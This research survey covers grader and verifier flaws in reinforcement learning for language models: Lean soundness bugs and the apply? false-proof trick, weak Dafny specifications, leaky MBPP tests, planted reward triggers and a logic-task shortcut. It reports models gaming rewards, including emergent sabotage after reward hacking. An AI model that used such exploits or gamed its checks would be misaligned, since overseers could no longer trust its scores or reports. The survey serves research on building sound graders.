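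No guard covers a hypothesis that the translator forgot. To find such errors, Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave language models the original problem, its translation and a description of one type of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 87% of the labelled errors, but about seven in ten of its warnings were false alarms. People also misjudge these cases. The paper's first example of a missing hypothesis is a linear algebra exercise whose translation omits the condition that a space has finite dimension. The paper treats this condition as necessary, but the translated theorem is more general and still true, because Lean's library uses the axiom of choice, which gives every subspace a complement in any dimension.

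In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu used a less resource-intensive method, scoring how similar each formal statement was in meaning to the original text. Of the miniF2F competition problems that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved, the method flagged 15.2% as mismatched, close to a rate that experts had found by hand. The similar rates don't show that the method and the experts flagged the same problems. A similarity score could easily miss a change from integers to natural numbers, because it alters only one symbol.

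### What a wrong statement does to the score

A false statement lowers the score of every model, because no correct proof of it exists. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified faults and corrected them by hand. The provers DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. In training, every attempt at a false statement earns zero, so the whole group of attempts wastes computing time and provides no training signal.

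A contradictory statement is more dangerous, because Lean can prove anything from a contradiction. An early version of a problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, concerned an infinite word that repeats with a minimal period N. The translation required that no number smaller than N be a period. But zero is smaller than N, and by Lean's definition it is always a period, since shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. The hypotheses therefore contradict each other. The paper includes a model's proof that uses this contradiction to finish in a few lines, without doing any of the combinatorics.

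The kernel is right to accept that proof, but as a grade on the original problem it is a repeatable false positive. A policy that learns to look for contradictory hypotheses first will keep earning rewards from similar problems. The fix is to require the smaller period to be greater than zero, much as the sorting grader needed to reject an empty list of results.

Statements that are too weak also raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested provers on ProofNet#, a corrected version of the undergraduate problem set ProofNet, and found that pass rates fell after its weakened statements were repaired. They also describe how Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, resolved one of Paul Erdős's problems by proving a formal version weaker than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof. Running a strong prover on every statement and reading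 the shortest proofs may therefore be a good way to find weak statements before training.

### A theorem that never reached the kernel

The front end can fail even when the statement is right. Thomas Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reported that Lean 4.9.0 gave no error for a supposed proof of `False`, the statement that has no proof. A simplified version has three lines:

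```lean
theorem bad : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

The tactic `apply?` searches Lean's library for theorems that might help, prints its suggestions, and fills the gap in the proof with a placeholder called `sorry`. People use placeholders to work on unfinished proofs, so Lean accepts them but prints a warning, which a grader can look for.

Lean also has a special placeholder for places where it has already reported an error. Lean hides later errors that involve this placeholder, since they would probably repeat the first one. In version 4.9.0, `apply?` inserted the placeholder without having reported anything. The line containing `Type _` then caused a genuine error of another kind. Lean hid that error because the message contained the placeholder, but it still stopped processing the theorem before adding it to the environment and printing the warning. The file therefore appeared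 to be free of errors even though the kernel had not checked the proof.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, had used this combination in its published results. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three affected proofs, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. DeepSeek had relied on a Lean interface that reports errors and warnings, but Lean produced neither for these proofs.

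| Check on the faulty proof in Lean 4.9.0 | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the editor | Passes | Lean has hidden the error and never prints the warning |
| Building the project, with warnings counted as failures | Passes | The same |
| lean4checker, which runs the kernel again on accepted theorems | Passes | The theorem is not among them |
| Listing the axioms the theorem uses | Fails | Lean reports that no such theorem exists |
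| An autograder for student homework | Fails | It looks for the required theorem and does not find it |

lean4checker fails here in the same way as the sorting grader's call to `all()`, because a check of every theorem succeeds when the theorem in question is missing. The earlier rule "no tests, no reward" has an exact counterpart, which is that a proof earns nothing unless the named theorem is in the environment. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, argued in the discussion that any automated grader should check this. Morrison classed the fault as a user interface bug, because nobody could use the supposed theorem to prove anything else. Jason Rute replied that Lean needed to supply a robust grader that was easy to use, since people would otherwise not bother.

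The flaw had little effect on ranking, since Rute expected DeepSeek's miniF2F score to fall by less than a percentage point. It could have affected training more. Rute notes that DeepSeek had described the trick as common in its smaller model, and if the same check supplied the training reward, every proof that used it would have earned full marks. Outsiders can't tell from the published proofs how often that happened. Yang and colleagues later ran the kernel on the 438 miniF2F proofs in DeepSeek's release and all of them passed, so the release presumably no longer contained the faulty proof.

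Zhu's original example had stopped working in Lean 4.13, after the order of the checks changed. Zhu then found a variant that still worked in the current version, and the developers fixed it within two days. DeepSeek had stayed on 4.9.0. Training teams often keep an old version, and therefore its bugs, so that their results remain comparable.

### Bugs in the kernel

A soundness bug lets the kernel itself accept a proof of `False`, from which any statement follows. In the summer of 2026, people found several of these bugs in Lean, mostly with the help of language models.

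Patrick Hulin found the first with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, according to the Lean Language Reference's note on *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), released on 22 July. Such a program already had simpler ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

The second bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar, who works on verified proof checkers, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it contained no placeholders. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix within an hour and released it the same day, according to Lean Language Reference's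 *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the cause in a postmortem excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. An inductive type is a data type defined by listing the ways to build it. When one inductive type appears inside the definition of another, the kernel generates and checks a simplified helper definition. The helper omitted any argument it did not use, so the kernel never checked that argument, and an attacker could put an invalid expression there. The front end does check these arguments, so the exploit had to bypass it and send the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura calls this an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's underlying theory.

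Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July. In September, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) listed fixes for three more. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three using the company's internal models. In one, the result of checking whether two expressions were equal depended on which checks the kernel had run before. Another was an overflow like the one in the sorting grader. Lean counts the references to each object in a 32-bit number, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the count wrap round and corrupt the object.

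That makes eight soundness bugs in about two months. The known exploits need deliberately constructed input, which people writing ordinary mathematics would be very unlikely to produce by accident. A weak policy would also be unlikely to produce it, because it would have to write the whole exploit before earning any reward, whereas the `apply?` trick takes a few words. A strong policy may be more likely to succeed. The September release notes attribute the last three bugs to adversarial testing with AI, and OpenAI's agent produced two separate exploits from one of those bugs.

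Graders can also weaken the guarantee by allowing proofs to use the tactic `native_decide`. It settles a question by running compiled code and trusting the result, so Lean's compiler must also be correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. Given an enormous starting position, the function's logical definition returned an empty text, while its compiled version returned the whole text. The security company used this disagreement to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and then to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

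Differential testing of the definition against the compiled code could find such a bug if the tests included extreme positions. A grader can defend against it more easily by rejecting proofs that use `native_decide`, which it can detect because they depend on an extra axiom. Whether it rejects them affects real scores, since 11 of the 197 miniF2F proofs from Kimina-Prover-72B in the *ProofGate* audit relied on this tactic.

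### Independent checkers and comparator

The main defence against kernel bugs is checking proofs with a second kernel. This is a form of differential testing, and the conditions for it are unusually good because both kernels implement the same rules. The best-known independent kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

Kumar's Collatz proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, but only by exploiting a second, unrelated bug. Someone else had already reported that bug, and nanoda no longer had it when Kumar published. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, as long as people keep both kernels up to date.

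Two kernels can also have the same bug. One of the September bugs let an attacker extract data from an object that was supposed to count only as a proof, and nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. A third checker, Lean4Lean, shared the Collatz bug with the official kernel because that part of its design was copied from the kernel.

Using a wider variety of checkers helps. Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, turned the Collatz bug into a test that every checker should reject. In *Test "nested-unused-param"*, 15 of 19 entries now reject it. An old official kernel and a program that only parses the file accept it, and the other two give no verdict. The 15 include several versions of the same programs, so they provide fewer than 15 independent checks.

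A second kernel does not help if the model can change the statement or tamper with the checking process. Comparator, a grader from Lean's developers, guards against both. The grader's author writes a challenge file with the statement, and the model supplies a solution file with the same statement and a proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results to a plain format with no runnable code. It checks that the statement and every definition it uses are the same in both files. It then confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms and runs the kernel on the exported solution, with nanoda as an optional second check.

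Comparator's documented steps suggest that it does address faults like the one in `apply?`, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it does not. Comparator requires the named theorem to be in the exported solution, and in Lean 4.9.0 the faulty theorem was not there to export. The homework autograder that caught the fault now uses comparator to confirm its verdicts. Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, a benchmark for formal mathematics, counts a problem as solved only if comparator accepts the solution.

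Comparator's guarantee depends on the sandbox working and on at least one kernel being correct. The Collatz exploit got past it, and so did one other bug on the August list, unless the user had also enabled a second kernel that lacked the bug. Tasks that leave a definition open expose another weakness. Suppose the model has to decide whether a conjecture C is true by filling in an answer X and proving that C and X are equivalent. The task's author expects X to be "true" or "false", but the model can pass every check by defining X as C and proving that C is equivalent to itself. Comparator's documentation therefore says that another reviewer, possibly a person, must look at all such answers.

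People who know Lean well disagree about how much this matters. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet between a formal-methods researcher and a Lean programmer. The researcher wins if, within a year, an AI-generated proof passes comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers who examine it need 48 hours or more to discover that it is flawed. The programmer also expects more soundness bugs, but believes that Lean's own inspection tools would soon expose an exploit. The programmer points out, for example, that writing the malformed Collatz definition as ordinary source code produces an immediate error.

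### Proofs about programs

Proof checkers can also grade programs. In the language Dafny, a programmer writes conditions on a function's inputs and results next to its code, and an automated solver tries to prove that the code always meets them. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used Dafny's verification results as a training reward for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

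The 618 training tasks came from competition problems that others had translated into Dafny. Each prompt gave a description, the formal conditions and an empty function to fill in. A program earned 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. The most obvious way to cheat is to change the conditions, so the grader compared them with the originals and gave 0 for any difference. It also gave 0 to programs with commands that switch verification off or tell Dafny to assume something false.

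The reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. If these are averages of the three-level reward, between 53% and 58% of the final programs passed verification, depending on how many of the others compiled. Tan examined the programs and found that the model was exploiting weak conditions instead of solving the tasks, so the gain is less remarkable than it looks for a model of this size.

In the sorting task, if the only formal condition is that the result be in order, Dafny will verify a function that always returns an empty list. The model can pass this way without changing the conditions. A single test with a known answer would expose the fault.

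Tan defines a stricter standard of success, which requires a program to pass verification, keep the original conditions and avoid forbidden commands. Tan calls the share of verified programs that fail this standard the hack rate. But the function that returns empty lists meets the standard, so the hack rate could be zero even if every program exploited a weak condition. Measuring that kind of hacking requires judging the conditions or using tests from the original problem.

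Tan then removed tasks with incomplete or exploitable conditions and trained again, this time letting the model read Dafny's error messages and revise its program. The share of programs that passed verification rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs used different tasks and procedures, so the difference between 58% and 31% does not measure how much of the first gain came from flawed conditions. The second result suggests that training with a reward from a program verifier can produce real improvement once tasks with flawed specifications are removed.

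### Proving the grader correct

In all these cases the grader checks proofs, but nobody has to prove anything about the grader itself. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) presents a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean, and proves that parts of the checker follow a formal specification of Lean's logic. This is possible because Lean can reason about programs written in Lean. The checker runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel, but it is still fast enough to check Lean's whole mathematics library.

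Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug in its handling of inductive types, one of the last areas not yet formalized. A checker that accepts a proof of `False` cannot be proved sound, so anyone completing the proof for that part would have got stuck at the missing check. Kumar's company uses Candle, which Kumar and others have verified and which checks proofs in a different logic.

Even a complete correctness proof of Lean4Lean would cover only one part of a grader, the step from a formal statement to a verdict. It would leave out the translation of the problem into that statement, the sandbox, and the script that turns the verdict into a reward. Lean would also have to check the proof, so a bug in its official kernel could in principle let a faulty proof pass. Checking the proof with several kernels reduces that risk.

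Temporal logic offers another way to prove something about a reward. It is a formal language for rules about the order of events, and for many such rules a program can generate the reward automatically. Take the rule that an agent must submit its work and must not edit a test file before it does. If each step of a session records one event, a machine with three states is enough to enforce this:

| Current state | After an edit to a test file | After a submission | After any other event |
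|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Violated | Done | Working |
| Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The machine starts in "working", and the agent earns 1 if the machine is in "done" when the session ends. The proof that this reward matches the rule follows the events in order. The machine stays in "working" until the first edit or submission. An edit moves it to "violated", a submission moves it to "done", and no later event changes the state. So the agent earns 1 exactly when a submission comes before any edit, however long the session lasts. Rules about endless behaviour, such as returning to a charger again and again, are harder to turn into rewards because no finite record can show whether the agent has obeyed them.

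The proof takes the list of events as given. Separate code has to read the session's log and decide which steps count as edits to a test file. If the agent changes a test through a link with a different name and that code misses the change, the machine stays in "working" and the submission earns 1.

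## Training experiments on faulty graders

An audit can show that a grader accepts wrong answers, but finding out whether this produces a worse model requires training one model on the faulty grader and another on a repaired version. Rajan audited coding tasks whose tests accept wrong patches and called this comparison the natural next step. Zhang (2026) ran it in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* and found almost no difference in how well the two models solved new problems. In other experiments, however, a single fault in the grader made a model useless.

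### Weak tests against strong tests

Zhang used MBPP, a set of short Python problems that the EvalPlus developers later added tests to. Half of the training runs rewarded programs for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other half for passing the EvalPlus tests, about 105 per problem. The runs were otherwise identical, with 250 training problems, GRPO with eight answers per group, 400 training steps, and five random seeds for each grader. The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, is very small, with 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang then scored all the trained models on 292 other problems using the EvalPlus tests.

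The original tests have specification gaps because there are too few of them, and a wrong program that passes once will pass every time.

Zhang preregistered the experiment by writing down the main questions and the analysis before collecting the data. Results that follow this plan are confirmatory, and Zhang labels the rest exploratory because someone who chooses an analysis after seeing the data can find patterns that are due to chance.

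In the main confirmatory result, models trained on the extra tests solved 0.20 percentage points more of the new problems. The upper 95% confidence bound on this difference is 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for calling the fault harmless. Zhang also used the extra tests for the final scoring, so any bias should have favoured the models trained on them.

The bound is less reassuring because training produced only a small gain. Both groups of models improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on the HumanEval problems, or about two points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain.

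In another confirmatory result, an audit that Zhang ran before training was a good predictor of which problems would later have failing programs rewarded. For each problem, Zhang drew 16 programs from the untrained model, took those that passed the original tests, and calculated what share of them failed the extra ones. Zhang calls this a static audit, but it runs the programs, so it is a form of differential testing. The audit's ranking of the problems had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the ranking seen in training, where 1 would be an exact match. During training on the original tests, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests on problems the audit had flagged, compared with 2.1% on the others.

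Zhang repeated the experiment with models from two other families, with 1.3 and 1 billion parameters, and the correlations were 0.81 and 0.70. Zhang then ran new 800-step training runs with both models to test whether false positives take over later in training. The share of groups in which only false positives earned a reward did not grow. This is weak evidence for the smaller model, because the test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

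### What the weak tests paid for

A program can fail an extra test and still be correct. In an exploratory analysis, Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main model that had failed the extra tests, using written rules that a person approved problem by problem. Of these, 47.57% were wrong (95% interval, 36.4% to 60.5%). The others failed for reasons such as an extra test that rejected correct code or used an input that the problem did not allow. The estimate began at 68.84% and fell as Zhang found more of these cases.

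The extra tests withheld reward from some correct programs, so the experiment compared two imperfect graders. A grader without faults might have helped the models more than the extra tests did.

The weak tests also made training look more successful than it was. The average training reward was 8.37 points higher than with the extra tests, but the model's performance on new problems was nearly the same.

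Zhang's exploratory results suggest that the models did not learn to exploit the weak tests. False positives accounted for about the same share of the reward at the start of training as later. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and Zhang found no signs of deliberate tricks. For the problem that most consistently rewarded wrong code, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model was not repeating one that had passed the tests.

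This is partly because a correct program and a false positive in the same group both earn a reward of 1, so they have the same advantage and training favours neither. Training can still favour false positives when a group contains no correct program. In 11.9% of the main model's groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the extra tests.

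One exploratory result suggests that training on leaky tests does some harm. On the 47 new problems where the original tests were leaky, the main model did 1.60 points better after training on the extra tests, while on the 81 clean MBPP problems the difference was 0.03 points. But five problems accounted for 60% of the effect, and one of the other two models differed by 1.39 points in the opposite direction. Zhang treats the result as an association that did not clearly replicate.

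### Errors that change at random

Random errors do less harm to training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP while reversing some of the grader's verdicts. In their main experiment, they made a new random draw each time a problem came up and, with probability p, reversed every verdict in its group.

Take the earlier example in which a grader accepts two of eight answers, which gives the accepted answers an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all eight verdicts are reversed, the two right answers get −1.73 and the six wrong ones get 0.58, exactly the opposite of the correct push. The average push is therefore

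(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

where A is the correct advantage. With 20% of groups reversed, training still pushes in the right direction on average, at 60% of full strength.

The trained models' average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the score from error-free training at every error rate up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. At 40% it fell substantially. Zhang cites this work as showing that training tolerates random errors of up to 15%, as do Gupta and Joshi. The current version of the work gives no threshold, and its confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points.

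The way errors are grouped also affects the final score. With 10% errors, reversing whole groups left the score at 0.883, compared with 0.884 without errors. Reversing individual answers at the same rate lowered it to 0.863, and reversing individual test results lowered it to 0.852. Errors in individual answers or test results can change which answers in a group rank highest, whereas whole-group errors either keep the ranking or reverse it completely. Each of the two lower scores comes from only two runs.

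The grader that Plesner and colleagues treat as error-free runs MBPP's original three tests, so it is essentially Zhang's weak grader. A wrong program that passes those tests counts as correct both in training and in the final score. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding random errors to a grader that already had persistent ones, and it can't detect harm from the persistent ones.

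### A threshold for random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate how bad a grader with random errors can be before training fails. Their measure of its quality is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

This is the same Youden's J that General Reasoning's team used to stop graders from paying for guesses, and it equals the average difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, so the average difference in advantage is J/σ. If p is now the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, and η is the learning rate, p changes over time as

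dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

The factors to the right of J are positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. Wrong answers become steadily rarer when J is positive and come to dominate when it is negative. When J is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers. The last two factors make learning slow when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and learning stops completely if the policy never produces a right answer.

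Rad and colleagues summarise the case where J is above zero as "rate, not fate", because the model eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect grader, though it can take much longer. With a perfect grader, the remaining error rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², so ten times as much training cuts it by a factor of 100. If the grader rejects some right answers, the error rate falls in proportion to 1/t, and the same cut requires a 100-fold increase in training.

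Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, and the results changed direction at J = 0, as predicted. But the results did not depend on J alone. Gupta and Joshi report from the same work that, at J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors. They also describe another team's experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of verdicts were reversed, even though J was still 0.4.

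A grader's average J can also differ from its J on a single problem. Suppose a grader always accepts both the right program and one wrong program. For those two programs, the false-positive rate is 1 and the false-negative rate is 0, so J is zero however good the grader is on other programs. The formula then predicts that training will favour neither program over the other, which fits the flat share of false positives in Zhang's experiment.

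A wrong reference answer is worse, because it makes the grader reject the right answer and accept a wrong one, so J is negative for that question. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests this case and challenges the view that RLVR is robust to noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, the experiments replaced reference answers to mathematics questions with the model's own mistakes. Replacing 10% of them lowered scores by 1.5 points on average, and replacing all of them lowered scores by 9.8.

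### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues planted faults in a grader for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with each fault. Training with a correct grader raised both models' accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

When the grader accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", OLMo learned to begin with that word but still did the sums. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3% once nearly every response earned a reward. When the trigger was the word "python", the model began writing code that it could not run and making up the output. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with the correct grader.

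The two bugs are equally simple, so the difference lies in what the model tends to do when it uses each word. Egashira and colleagues measure this as the average true advantage of the responses that contain the trigger:

C(t) = sum of the true advantages of responses containing t / number of such responses

A trigger with a negative C(t) tends to appear in worse answers than usual. If it is also common in the untrained model's responses, rewarding it makes the model worse. If it is rare, the policy may stop producing it before learning that it is rewarded. A developer could estimate C(t) and the trigger's frequency before training by sampling from the starting model, but only if someone already suspects the trigger and there is a reliable way to score the samples.

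A grader with a lower error rate can still do more harm. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the grader accepted any number close enough to the right answer, and the model's accuracy stopped improving early. They then made the grader stricter by accepting errors on only one side of the right answer. This reduced the number of wrong answers accepted at the start but produced a worse model, apparently because the model learned to aim too high or too low.

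Even extreme false negatives did less damage. When the grader rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo kept writing English but added repeated words that caused the language detector to misclassify the text.

Scoring one step in ten with a correct grader was enough to restore most of the learning in runs that had stopped improving, but preventing a collapse required scoring one step in two with it. In most cases, the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

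### A repaired grader in a logic task

Egashira and colleagues invented their triggers, but *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a gap that a careful author could easily leave in a grader. The model is told which of several trains go east and has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The grader applies the rule to the same trains and checks the directions.

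A model can pass without finding a rule by answering "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east" and so on. To prevent this, Helff and colleagues wrote a second grader that renames all the trains and cars before applying the answer, so a list of names fails while a real rule still works. The requirement that renaming must not change the verdict is a metamorphic relation, which a tester could have written as a property-based test.

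In one experiment, two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO were trained identically except that one was rewarded by the original grader and the other by a stricter version with one extra rule. When the original grader supplied the reward, the scores from both graders rose together until about step 250. After that, the original grader's score kept rising while the stricter grader's levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. When the stricter grader supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero. This is direct evidence that one extra rule in a grader can change what a model learns, though it comes from a single run with each grader.

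### Language models as graders

Some graders are language models, and their errors tend to follow patterns in the text they read. Plesner and colleagues replaced the MBPP tests with a judge model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the reward from the judge kept rising. They trained only one policy with each judge.

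A later study, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), is about language models that check medical, legal and financial answers against lists of criteria. It did not test reward code. "Cheap" refers to the price, although the title could suggest that grader quality hardly matters. Grading a thousand medical tasks cost $0.45 with the open model Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that supplied the reference verdicts. Policies trained with Gemma scored on average one point below the best result from any judge in the comparison. The comparison did not include policies trained with the expensive reference models.

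Closer agreement with the reference verdicts didn't always produce a better policy. On the medical tasks, one judge agreed with them more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with it scored 0.37, while the policy trained with Grok scored 0.46. Very weak judges did harm, and one left the smallest policy well below its score before training. The study supports comparing inexpensive judges by the policies they produce, but not leaving a known bug in place.

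### How a learned exploit spreads

Some released models also use the shortcut that Helff and colleagues trained into a model. On the 250 hardest logic tasks, GPT-5 nano listed names instead of giving a rule 184 times, and GPT-5 mini did so 59 times at its highest reasoning effort. GPT-5 did so once and GPT-4o never did. OpenAI has not published how it trained these models, so Helff and colleagues can only presume that RLVR is the cause. The open Olmo models allow a clearer comparison, because Olmo 3.1 32B had the same set-up as Olmo 3 32B but more reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 32B never used the shortcut, while Olmo 3.1 32B used it on 13 of 1,000 tasks.

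Exploits can also spread through training examples. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first trained on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without the examples also learned to hack, but their performance levelled off.

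Training a model to cheat led to the widest range of other misbehaviour in an experiment at Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) told a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding environments where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and also became more likely to cooperate with malicious users and to sabotage code. When the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared. This suggests that the model generalised from the idea of doing something forbidden.

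That mechanism may not apply to weak tests. Zhang points out that the false positives on MBPP look like honest mistakes rather than cheating, although the experiment did not test for wider misbehaviour. On this evidence, fixing a bug that a model can exploit only by tampering with its tests should take priority over fixing one that lets honest mistakes pass, even if both have the same error rate.

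### Why the results differ

The experiments' results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the experiments involved different faults. In the table, "shortcut" means a trick that earns reward on any task.

| Experiment | Fault | Same wrong verdict every time? | Shortcut available? | Policy size and training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Too few tests | Yes | None found | 1 to 1.5 billion; 400 to 800 steps | Inflated reward, little or no loss of ability |
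| Plesner and colleagues | Verdicts reversed at random | No | No | 8 billion; about 260 steps | Small losses up to 30% errors |
| Rad and colleagues | Verdicts reversed at random | No | No | 3 billion; two passes through the data | Slower learning if J is above zero, decline if below |
| Egashira and colleagues | A word or an inexact answer earns the reward | Yes | Yes | 1.7 and 7 billion; 500 steps | Progress stops, or ability collapses |
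| Helff and colleagues | The grader checks only the listed trains | Yes | Yes | 7 billion; 500 steps | True performance levels off from about step 250 |

The availability of a shortcut explains the damage better than persistence alone, since the errors in Zhang's study were persistent too. Writing "python" or listing the trains works across problems, whereas a wrong program that passes one MBPP problem is no use on the next, so the policy would have to learn each false positive separately. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude in their survey that the harm depends more on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error than on how often the grader errs.

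Model size could still matter. Larger models may find shortcuts in tests that Zhang's small models could pass only by accident, and their mistakes may be harder to spot. In a separate exploratory study, Zhang asked two language models to tell rewarded wrong programs from correct ones by reading the code. On programs from the small policies, one model had an 89% chance of ranking a correct program above a wrong one, and the other had a 79% chance. On programs they had written themselves, the chances were 62% and 64%, although the two sets of programs differed in other ways. However, more capable models do not always exploit shortcuts more, since GPT-5 used the logic shortcut far less than GPT-5 nano.

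Training length is hard to compare across experiments because a step covers a different number of answers in each. The logic model began to exploit its grader after about 250 steps, so Zhang's runs were not obviously too short. But the Olmo 3.1 result shows that a shortcut can appear with further training.

None of these experiments planted an ordinary implementation bug, such as an overflow or a mishandled empty list of test results. Many such bugs can provide a shortcut. If a grader gives full marks whenever no tests run, a program can pass every problem by preventing the tests from running. The experiments with shortcuts are therefore probably a better guide to the harm from that kind of bug than Zhang's experiment.

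### An experiment that could decide

One experiment could separate these explanations by training the same models on the same programming problems with four graders. The first would use a large set of hand-checked tests. The second would use the original weak tests. The third would be the first grader with random errors added at the same overall rate as the errors in the weak tests. The fourth would be the first grader with one planted bug that could be exploited on every problem. Before this training, the models would need to trigger the bug about as often as they pass the weak tests with wrong code.

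If the harm comes from shortcuts, the fourth grader should do serious damage at every model size, while the second does little. If Zhang found no harm because the models were small, the harm from the weak tests should grow between, say, 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. If the runs were too short, the harm should grow with the number of steps. All the models would need a final test on new problems, scored by a separate set of checked tests.

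The experiment would need more seeds than Zhang's, which used five per grader and had a 90% interval of roughly 0.6 points on either side of the difference. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it would take about 20 seeds per grader.

A fifth grading program would directly measure how much verification tools help. Engineers who didn't know about the planted bug would get a version containing both the bug and the weak tests, and a fixed number of hours to repair it with static analysis, fuzzing and property-based testing. Comparing a model trained on the repaired program with one trained on the unrepaired version would show how much the tools had helped. Comparing it with the model trained on the first grading program would show how much harm the missed faults had caused.

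## What theory says about the limits

Even with unlimited hours, the engineers in the proposed experiment would probably miss some faults, partly for mathematical reasons. However, the known limits apply to different tools, and most still allow a tool to do a good deal.

### Questions that no tool can always answer

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it will finish. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) extended this to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general method can sort all programs into the two groups. The theorem applies only to behaviour, so a tool can still always determine whether a program's text contains the word `eval`.

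No tool can determine, for every grader, whether it gives full marks to an empty answer. For any program P, we can write a grader that runs P, ignores its result and returns 1. This grader gives an empty answer full marks exactly when P finishes. A tool that worked on every grader could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

An analyser must therefore miss some faults, raise some false alarms, or sometimes give no answer. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2024) states that automated reasoning about software generally has to involve approximation. The theorem also applies to the grader's own task when the model's output is a program. No grader can correctly decide for every program whether that program sorts every list correctly, because this is a question about behaviour.

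Rice conceded that special methods will exist for particular functions, and this is the best reply to his theorem. Astrée, an analyser for C programs that don't use recursion or request memory while running, reports every possible run-time error, including overflow and division by zero, in exchange for some false alarms. In 2003 it proved that the 132,000 lines of flight control software in the Airbus A340 had no such errors, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. The analysis took 80 minutes and raised no false alarms.

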